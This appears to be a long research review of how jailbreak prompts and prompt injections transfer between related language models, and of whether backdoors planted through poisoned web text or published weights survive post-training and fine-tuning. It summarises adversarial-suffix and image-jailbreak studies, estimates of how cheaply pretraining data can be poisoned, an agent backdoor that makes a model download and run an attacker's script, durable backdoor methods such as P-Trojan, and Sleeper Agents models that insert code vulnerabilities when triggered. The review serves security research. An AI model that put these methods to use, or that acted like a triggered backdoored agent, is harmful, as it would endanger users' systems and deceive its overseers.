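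Similarity rose in all three pairs. The Gemma pair gained the most, going from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 neighbours in 100 instead of 44. Prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, at every strength threshold the researchers tried. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and new suffixes optimised on the student. The teacher had not changed, so transfer improved because the student had become a better stand-in for it.

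The experiment shows that training on a model's harmless outputs is enough to make jailbreaks transfer to it more often. It is weaker evidence that representations are the cause, since distillation changes the student's writing as well as its representations. Gains in transfer also didn't closely follow gains in similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues suggest is because they measured similarity at only one layer. They tried only three pairs and one training recipe. A stricter test would check whether distilling from a third model raises transfer to the same target.

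### What makes a prompt strong

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of a prompt's strength inside the model. They relied on an earlier finding that many chat models have a refusal direction, v, which is the average activation vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. The effect of an adversarial suffix can then be expressed as a push:

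push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

Here a is the activation vector for the request alone, a′ is the vector for the request with the suffix, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far a vector extends along v. A large positive push means the suffix has moved the activations a long way from refusal.

In one study, researchers ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four chat models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Suffixes that pushed further away from the refusal direction were more likely to work in new settings. Movement at right angles to that direction also helped, but less, and by an amount that depended on the model. Requests that were less aligned with the refusal direction before a suffix was added were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in whether a suffix found for one worked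 on the other.

This fits the idea that a prompt survives changes to the weights if it has a wide enough margin. But the mechanism doesn't require a common ancestor, because a suffix could push two unrelated models away from refusal. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. The difference in resistance can explain this, but similarity can't, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which would hide any difference between them.

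### Ancestry and general likeness

If shared representations explain transfer between unrelated models too, a high transfer rate within a lineage may owe little to descent. A distinction drawn by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, helps to separate the two. They call a prompt data-specific if it is the kind of text that would naturally come before a harmful answer, such as a request rephrased in the past tense. Most models learn from much the same text, so a prompt like this tends to work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to draw out a harmful answer according to the data but likely to do so on one particular model. In symbols, with q̃(x) for how likely prompt x is to accompany a harmful answer in the data, and p̃₁(x) and p̃₂(x) for the corresponding likelihoods under two models:

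data-specific: q̃(x) ≈ p̃₁(x) ≈ p̃₂(x)

model-specific: q̃(x) < p̃₁(x), and usually p̃₁(x) ≫ p̃₂(x)

Hu and colleagues describe GCG prompts as model-specific. When they attacked Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting prompts on five other models, GCG prompts transferred much less successfully than natural-looking prompts generated by a text diffusion model. Two of the five targets were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, so the combined score covers both its descendants and unrelated models.

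In Tan and colleagues' results, GCG prompts did poorly on models from the wrong base and guided prompts often worked, which fits the two kinds of prompt. The guided prompts also look more natural, and a filter that rejects improbable text stopped none of them on the four bases where the researchers tried it. But the definitions don't cover a derivative, which is neither the same model nor an independent one. The GCG prompts that still worked after fine-tuning are specific to a lineage and are the best evidence that descent itself matters.

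A study of prompt injection shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a shared base model from that of other similarities between models. Prompt injection hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to find text that made such instructions work on Qwen3-4B. They then tried the successful injections on seven other models, using simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's task, in per cent.

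| Model | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The contrast is sharp, but the larger Qwen3 models belong to the same family as Qwen3-4B and are not derived from it. The models share a tokenizer and pretraining data, and they are also linked by distillation, which was enough to raise transfer between models with no weights in common in Angell and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that an attack can transfer within a family even when neither model is derived from the other, although Tan and colleagues saw almost no such transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 when they used GCG.

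Two other details weaken the gap between families as evidence that transfer depends on shared ancestry. First, GPT-5 also resisted direct attack. The best method that Hofer and colleagues ran against it, with repeated queries, succeeded only 4.7 per cent of the time, and a target that resistant would give a low figure whatever its ancestry. Second, each injection contains the attacker's instruction in plain words. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone succeeded about 25 per cent of the time in the messaging tasks and 20 per cent in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two. Some of the successes on the larger Qwen3 models may therefore have needed no transferable text.

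### Images that fail on close relatives

Adversarial images show most clearly that models can share parts without having the same weaknesses. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept images. Developers usually build such models from existing parts, so two of them can contain the same encoder and start from the same language model.

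Schaeffer and colleagues optimised a separate image against each of 30 of these models. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Only much more closely related models shared the weakness. Four such models had started with identical weights, including the projector's, and had trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the model it was made for. The image didn't transfer at all when the only difference was that one model had trained in two stages instead of one.

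They also tested direct descent. They made an image for a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions that had trained further on the same data. The effect shrank as training went on. After three passes, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the roughly 30 per cent without an attack. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, changing the number of passes made little difference to guided text prompts. An image tuned pixel by pixel to one set of weights seems to stop working after much smaller changes to those weights than a guided text prompt does.

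The researchers restored most of the effect by optimising an image against a larger group of eight close relatives of the target. The image then worked on the target almost as well as an image can, although the two-stage model remained resistant. Wang and colleagues achieved a similar result for fine-tunes of Qwen2-VL by adding random noise to the encoder during the search. Both methods find an image that works on many slightly different models, which makes it more likely to work on another. The guided text search also uses several fine-tunes of the same base, which may be part of the reason it transfers so much better than GCG.

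### Weaknesses that fine-tuning removes or adds

Fine-tuning can disrupt the search for adversarial suffixes. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained small LoRA adapters that make certain tokens look like progress without leading to a harmful answer. The search then either stalls or produces a suffix that contains those tokens and can be traced. Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01 per cent and an average tracing rate of 87.9 per cent. The adapters needed about 16 megabytes of memory, so a very small change to the weights can have a large effect on one kind of attack.

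Their threat model, however, lets the attacker search on the defended model. Someone who searches on the public base never encounters the traps, so a low success rate for searches on the defended model doesn't guarantee a low one for prompts transferred from the base. Tan and colleagues tested transferred prompts against circuit breakers, another adapter-based defence, which disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers. On fine-tunes of four bases, it lowered the guided search's transfer success rate from 67–89 per cent to 52–67 per cent. Training a model to resist prompts found on its base seems harder than training it to resist a search on the protected model, although these were different defences against different attacks.

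Fine-tuning can also create a weakness. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) tested whether Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1 8B, could recognise malicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language. He rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, for example by using a command's short name or changing its capitalisation. Foundation-Sec missed several kinds of rewritten script. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B missed none of them, although it was less accurate than Foundation-Sec on ordinary scripts.

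Both models make the decision in much the same place, which Fetterman traced to a few attention heads in one layer. Interfering with four of these heads reduced Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious" by about 81 per cent. He found the same route in Llama, but the two models used it differently. When he removed the name of a common download command from malicious scripts, Llama became less confident that they were malicious and Foundation-Sec became more confident. A derived model can therefore keep its base model's representations and still behave differently.

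By Fetterman's own account, Foundation-Sec was built from the raw pretrained Llama model, through further pretraining on security texts and then instruction tuning. The Llama chat model, which he treats as Foundation-Sec's base, was built from the same raw model, so a route that appears in both very probably comes from there. The origin of the weakness is less certain. Foundation-Sec's training may have introduced it, as Fetterman argues, or the raw model may already have had it and Meta's post-training may have removed it from the chat model.

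### Can a prompt travel from child to parent?

Ogawa and colleagues observed that a vulnerability passes from a parent model to its child, but not from child to parent. This is true of a flaw's origin. If Foundation-Sec's training did create its blind spot, the raw Llama model can't have acquired it, because nobody changed that model's weights.

Prompts don't have to transfer in the direction of training, from parent to child. A prompt found on a child model may exploit a weakness the child inherited, in which case it can also work on other models that inherited the same weakness. Prompts transferred this way between Tan and colleagues' fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B. Image attacks transferred partially between Schaeffer and colleagues' identically initialised models. In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, prompts found on the student worked better on the teacher, even though the student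 had learned from the teacher.

None of these experiments tested whether a text prompt found on a fine-tune also works on its base model, but that transfer should usually be easier than transfer to a sibling. A fine-tune's weights differ from the base's by ΔW₁ and from a sibling's by ΔW₁ − ΔW₂, where ΔW₂ is the sibling's own change from the base. If the two changes are unrelated and equal in size, the sibling is about 1.4 times as far away as the base. Distance in weights is only a rough guide to behaviour, as the small adapters show. When someone reports a prompt against one derivative, testing it on the base is an easy first check. If it works there, the cause is probably in the shared weights, and other derivatives may be exposed too. If it fails, the flaw may be specific to that fine-tune, or the prompt may be too fragile to survive the difference in weights.

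## Does a backdoor planted in pretraining survive the training that follows?

Some backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, and others disappear. Every model built from the raw model's weights, W₀, starts out with any backdoor that pretraining left in them.

An attacker could plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers by posting documents on the public web, where most pretraining text comes from. There is far too much of this text for people to read. If enough documents link a certain trigger to a certain behaviour, the model may learn the link, and the developer would then publish the weights without knowing about it. A company that builds on the raw model gets the backdoor at full strength, while one that builds on the chat version gets whatever remains after the developer's post-training. Since developers collect text from much the same web, the same documents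 could also reach several base models that have no weights in common.

### How much of the training data could an outsider write?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia before developers copy it. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so an attacker could have written almost 0.3 per cent of that data through Wikipedia alone.

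Wikipedia is a very small part of some newer datasets. It accounts for 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a later OLMo dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at public comment sections instead, and estimated the chance that text aimed at a random web page would end up in a training dataset:

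0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first factor is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of comments that remain after software converts the page to plain text, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the usual quality filters. The researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of pages and posted nothing on the live web. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They also tested online advertisements, which left no usable text in the data.

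### What earlier experiments found after post-training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data could survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chat assistants with instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

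The researchers planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, which took effect when a trigger appeared. One made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth behaviour needed no trigger and made the model favour a particular product or false claim.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. After post-training, some models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger they behaved like unpoisoned models. This backdoor still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. The instruction-repeating backdoor and the planted preferences also survived, but the jailbreak backdoor didn't. Its trigger often made the model incoherent, but an automatic classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers.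 Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to produce a coherent harmful answer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker did not need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a very large amount of text for a large model. They trained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the gibberish backdoor. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline for efficient training, and the others on half or twice that amount. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the 13B model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training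 tokens.

This result describes what a model learns before post-training. Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, but a limited test they ran suggests they may not. They planted a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German, in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

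In both studies, the backdoors that disappeared were ones that post-training worked against directly. Safety training teaches a model to refuse the harmful requests that the jailbreak backdoor makes it answer, and the German questions taught the model to answer in English. Nothing in post-training similarly opposed the backdoor that makes a model repeat its instructions. This pattern is only suggestive, because the gibberish backdoor survived even though all instruction tuning rewards coherent answers.

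### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could plant an action in a model. They built command-line agents, models that answer a request with a command for a computer to execute. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed association in the weights would be enough for many different attacks.

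The researchers used the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights but trained every model from scratch, so the results are not evidence of a backdoor in the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1 per cent (roughly 500,000 short documents) were poisoned.

The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the agent was in use.

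Post-training used only clean data. It began with instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks, and continued with DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers to improve safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could score.

To measure the backdoor, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and sampled 32 responses to each prompt. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. They argue that this is the right measure because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, in per cent, with the single-attempt rate in the last column.

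| Trigger | Model size | Raw model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final agent | Final agent, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
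| Rare string | 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

For the 4B model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning activated the backdoor, and the two later stages barely changed the rate. The final agent gave the attacker's command in about half of single attempts.

The rare string was much weaker, with a rate of 10.5 per cent over 32 attempts and 1.8 per cent for one. These two figures also show that the successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every attempt on every prompt had the same 1.8 per cent chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

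1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

or 44 per cent. The actual share was about a quarter of that. Roughly nine prompts in ten never produced the command, and the rest produced it about once in every six attempts.

The gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may not come from the triggers alone, because the two sets of prompts asked for different things. The ordinary-text prompts asked for software or machines to be set up, and downloading and running a script is a natural answer to that. The rare-string prompts asked for unrelated tasks such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would put both triggers into the same requests.

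The backdoor did depend on the poison, since models trained without it never produced the command on any test prompt. The poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of responses to the rare-string prompts without the trigger, and never on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line tasks. The ordinary-text backdoor worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. However, the reported controls don't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the tests don't show how much of that backdoor's effect depends on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

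The form of the poison made a large difference. The results in the table come from documents that stated the association between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. When the poisoned documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the final rates for the 4B model were 3.2 per cent with ordinary text and zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a learned way of responding, but don't correct false information the model has learned about which command a situation calls for. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, filters for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the more durable poison.

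The researchers counted a test as a success if the command appeared in the model's response. They didn't run the commands, but a second model judged that over 90 per cent would have worked as written. Whether they did harm would depend on the software around the model, which might require the user's confirmation or block the download.

### Why was the backdoor hard to see in the raw model?

With the rare string in the prompt, the raw 4B models produced the command for about four prompts in a thousand, even with 32 attempts at each. After instruction tuning, they produced it for 131 in a thousand. The instruction-tuning data contained no poison, so the association between the string and the command must already have been in the weights.

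Hu and colleagues explain that a raw model hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. It continues text, so it may follow a request with more of the same message instead of a command that answers it. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reply with commands, so the planted association can affect its output. Examples from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their raw 7B models repeated a prompt or favoured a product as planned when the researchers used one of the chat formats from the poisoned documents.

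In one run, though, the backdoor was already visible before post-training. The three raw 4B models with the ordinary-text trigger averaged 30.2 per cent, but their rates ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent, and the average implies that the third was at about 4 per cent. After post-training, all three were between 88 and 97 per cent, so a low rate in the raw model did not mean that the final agent would be safe.

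Some backdoors can't be measured in the raw model, even in principle. Souly and colleagues point out that a raw model will normally continue a harmful request with harmful text, with or without a trigger. A jailbreak backdoor can therefore be measured only after the model has been trained to refuse.

A developer could therefore test a raw model before release, find nothing, and later see the backdoor appear in its own chat version and in derivatives made by other companies. It would be better to also instruction-tune a trial copy and test that, with many attempts per prompt. This would still be harder for a developer who doesn't know the trigger than for researchers who do. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 for the unpoisoned one.

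### Are a few hundred documents enough?

The finding that 250 documents suffice did not hold for the agent backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor's success rate was zero after every stage of post-training at all three model sizes. They tested both triggers on the two smaller models but only the ordinary-text trigger on the 4B model.

Document length may explain some of the difference. The documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and those in the agent experiment about 200, so 250 of the longer documents contain nearly as much text as 2,100 of the shorter ones. With 2,500 short documents and the rare string as the trigger, the final 4B agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of prompts, and in 0.07 per cent of single attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. This is evidence that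 a trace of the backdoor survived, but it comes from one training run, and the rates are far below the 92.7 per cent in the main result.

Other runs suggest that chance plays a large part. A 1.7B model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 per cent with the rare string. A 4B model with the same number in 100 billion tokens reached 0.8 per cent, and the 1.7B models with ten times as many documents averaged 4.0 per cent. Each 50,000-document result comes from a single run, so the two can't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for survival.

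How practical the attack is depends on whether it requires poisoning a fixed share of the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that placing 500,000 documents through comment sections would take nearly 400 million attempts. If the share matters, an attacker would need far more documents to poison a released model. Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as in this experiment, so poisoning 0.1 per cent of them would take 36 billion tokens.

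### Would larger models keep the backdoor?

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6B to 51.9 per cent at 1.7B and 92.7 per cent at 4B. The rise is large, but it rests on three runs at each of three sizes. Runs ranged from 0.5 to 31 per cent for the 0.6B model and from 24 to 84 per cent for the 1.7B model, so the two ranges overlap. The 4B results are clearly above those of the 0.6B model but only just above the best 1.7B run.

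Other experiments don't show the same trend. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the instruction-repeating backdoor but saw no clear effect of size for the other behaviours. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference between companies. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the bias from pretraining, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The two results can both be right, because Graf and colleagues used smaller models and a bias with no trigger. Post-training may correct a planted preference by accident because the preference affects ordinary questions, but clean training data may never contain a backdoor's trigger.

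Longer training could also change the outcome. The extra clean text might wear a backdoor away, as it slowly did in Pythia, but a more capable model might learn a complicated behaviour that the small ones couldn't. Developers now often add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Their post-training was also light compared with a commercial agent's, and the final 4B agents matched the expected command exactly on only about 11 per cent of ordinary tasks.

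Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando co-wrote all three backdoor studies, so an independent replication would be valuable. Having several teams post-train the same poisoned base model, each in its own way, would be even more useful. The agent experiment used a single recipe, so it shows that a backdoor can reach a finished product but not how many models derived from the same base would keep it.

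## Does a backdoor in a released model survive fine-tuning by its users?

A backdoor in a released model often survives fine-tuning by its users, though usually in a weaker form. In experiments on language models, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) has ranged from zero to 100 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. The rate depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, what data the users trained on and how long they trained.

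An attacker who publishes a model has more control than one who posts poisoned documents on the web and hopes a developer collects them. The publisher changes the weights directly and checks that the backdoor works before uploading the model. Everyone who fine-tunes that model starts with a working backdoor and doesn't know the trigger.

### Weight poisoning and Sleeper Agents

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning in BERT, a small language model that many developers were then fine-tuning to classify text. They trained poisoned weights that linked a few rare keywords to the attacker's preferred label, then fine-tuned those weights on clean data as an unsuspecting user would. They measured the label flip rate, which for film reviews is the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive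 once a keyword was added.

The simplest method, BadNet, trains the model on poisoned examples and does nothing to make the backdoor last. On film reviews, its flip rate after fine-tuning was 100 per cent when the attacker had poisoned the model with the users' own dataset, and 100, 100 and 14.5 per cent with three other review datasets as substitutes. A method designed to survive fine-tuning reached 100 per cent in all four cases. Its flip rate was 97 to 100 per cent on toxic language detection but only 58 to 61 per cent on spam detection, perhaps because spam emails contain many other signs of spam.

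More aggressive fine-tuning, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, removed part of the backdoor. The flip rate on film reviews fell to between 50 and 63 per cent for the durable method and between 10 and 40 per cent for BadNet. On toxic language, the durable method's flip rate stayed between 82 and 100 per cent. The same settings lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two points.

While the users in these experiments only wanted a classifier, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor, such as one that inserts vulnerabilities into code. Some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause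 bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they misbehaved only when it was present.

The reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that, in one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training. Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

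*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted almost disappeared after clean fine-tuning.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Kurita and colleagues explained survival with a formula that later studies also use. Let θ be the model's weights and g_c the gradient of its loss on the clean data. One step of fine-tuning subtracts ηg_c from θ, where η is the learning rate. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour, and let g_b be its gradient. Then, for a small step,

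L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if the dot product g_b · g_c is negative, because the step raises the backdoor loss. It strengthens the backdoor if the dot product is positive and leaves it almost unchanged if the dot product is zero.

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ from two features of the input, h₁ and h₂. A higher score makes the model more likely to run a command instead of answering in words. The attacker has set the weights (w₁, w₂) to (0, 1). The trigger produces the features (0, 1), so a triggered input has a score equal to w₂, which is 1.

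Users then fine-tune the model on questions that call for an answer in words, for which the correct score is −1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.25. The table compares two possible tasks, neither of which contains the trigger.

| Clean task | Features | Starting gradient g_c | Weights after one step | Weights once the task is learned | Final score on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
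| Mathematics questions | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.25, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Questions about code | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The mathematics questions don't use the second feature, so training on them never changes w₂, however long it runs. The code questions use both features, and learning to answer them also erases the planted behaviour. If the backdoor loss is −w₂, then g_b is (0, −1), and the dot product is 0 for the mathematics questions and −2 for the code questions. With a learning rate of 0.25, the formula predicts that training on the code questions will raise the backdoor loss by 0.5, which matches the fall in w₂ from 1 to 0.5.

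Clean data can also strengthen the backdoor. If the questions about code called for a command, so that the correct score was 3, training would raise w₂ from 1 to 2.

A stronger backdoor can survive the task that erased the weaker one. If w₂ starts at 3 instead of 1, training on the questions about code ends with weights of (−2, 1). The trigger still gives a score of 1, and more training on the same questions won't change that, because the model already answers them all correctly and the gradient is zero.

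In a real model, the gradients change as training proceeds, so the formula describes only the next small step. It still explains why rare keywords make durable triggers. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, its row of the embedding table gets almost no gradient, and LoRA in its usual form doesn't train that table at all.

The keyword's embedding row held only part of the backdoor, and the rest was in weights that clean training could change. When Kurita and colleagues changed only the keywords' embeddings, the flip rate after aggressive fine-tuning was 30 to 39 per cent, compared with 50 to 63 per cent for their full method.

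Fine-tuning on clean data changes a model's weights, so it can't overwrite a backdoor built into the network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) took image models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned training data faded slowly, and one that the attacker had set by hand in the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data. The architectural backdoor remained after many passes.

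### Two rounds of clean fine-tuning

A model in the middle of a lineage may go through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made a model refuse to classify a film review. They first fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems. They mixed some of the reviews into the second round, which is a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task.

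The researchers compared four ways of planting a backdoor. BadNet used rare tokens as the trigger, and BadNet-CE chose trigger tokens that made the planted response more likely. BadEdit changed the weights directly. The researchers' own method, P-Trojan, chose a trigger that made the backdoor's gradient point in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient. The table gives the attack success rate (%) at release and after the first and second rounds.

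| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Fine-tuning barely affected P-Trojan but nearly removed BadNet from the two larger models. BadEdit mostly survived, but it had never worked on more than about two-thirds of inputs. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the success rate of the BadNet-CE backdoor fell to 4 per cent after the first round of fine-tuning, then rose to 17 per cent after the second. So a backdoor that one developer has almost removed can regain some strength when somebody else trains the model further.

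Cui and colleagues attribute P-Trojan's survival to the similarity between the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), this similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. These results fit the explanation only loosely, because 0.20 is still positive. According to the formula, clean training should therefore slightly strengthen BadNet, but its success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent. This may be because the researchers measured gradients with respect to the model's internal vectors, whereas the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights.

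In tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, measures that preserved the model's accuracy on film reviews also preserved the P-Trojan backdoor. When the researchers left the reviews out of the second round, the backdoor's success rate was 67 per cent and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81 per cent. Mixing in reviews kept the success rate at 100 per cent and accuracy at 88 per cent. Freezing part of the model also kept the success rate at 100 per cent and gave 95 per cent accuracy on reviews, but the model then solved only about 10 per cent of the programming problems.

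Cui and colleagues present clean training on the attacker's target task as the worst case for the attacker. That is true of BadNet, but P-Trojan's trigger was chosen to match the gradients of that task, so training on the film reviews probably helped it survive. Task similarity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives. Training on a task similar to the attacker's is more likely to change the weights that the backdoor uses, but the change can weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

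Users might also have noticed that one of the P-Trojan models was worse at mathematics. After both rounds, the 1.5B model solved 41 per cent of the problems, compared with 59 per cent for a model without a backdoor. When the researchers reversed the order of the rounds, the backdoored model solved 58 per cent and the backdoor's success rate was 98 per cent, so the backdoor doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

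Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, tested a backdoor triggered by input length. They used poisoned programming data to teach a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions, whenever the input passed a certain number of tokens. At first, the model did this on every test input a few tokens past the threshold. After they fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40 per cent.

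The backdoor was still in the fine-tuned model, but users could not have detected it from the model's accuracy. The model classified 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean model.

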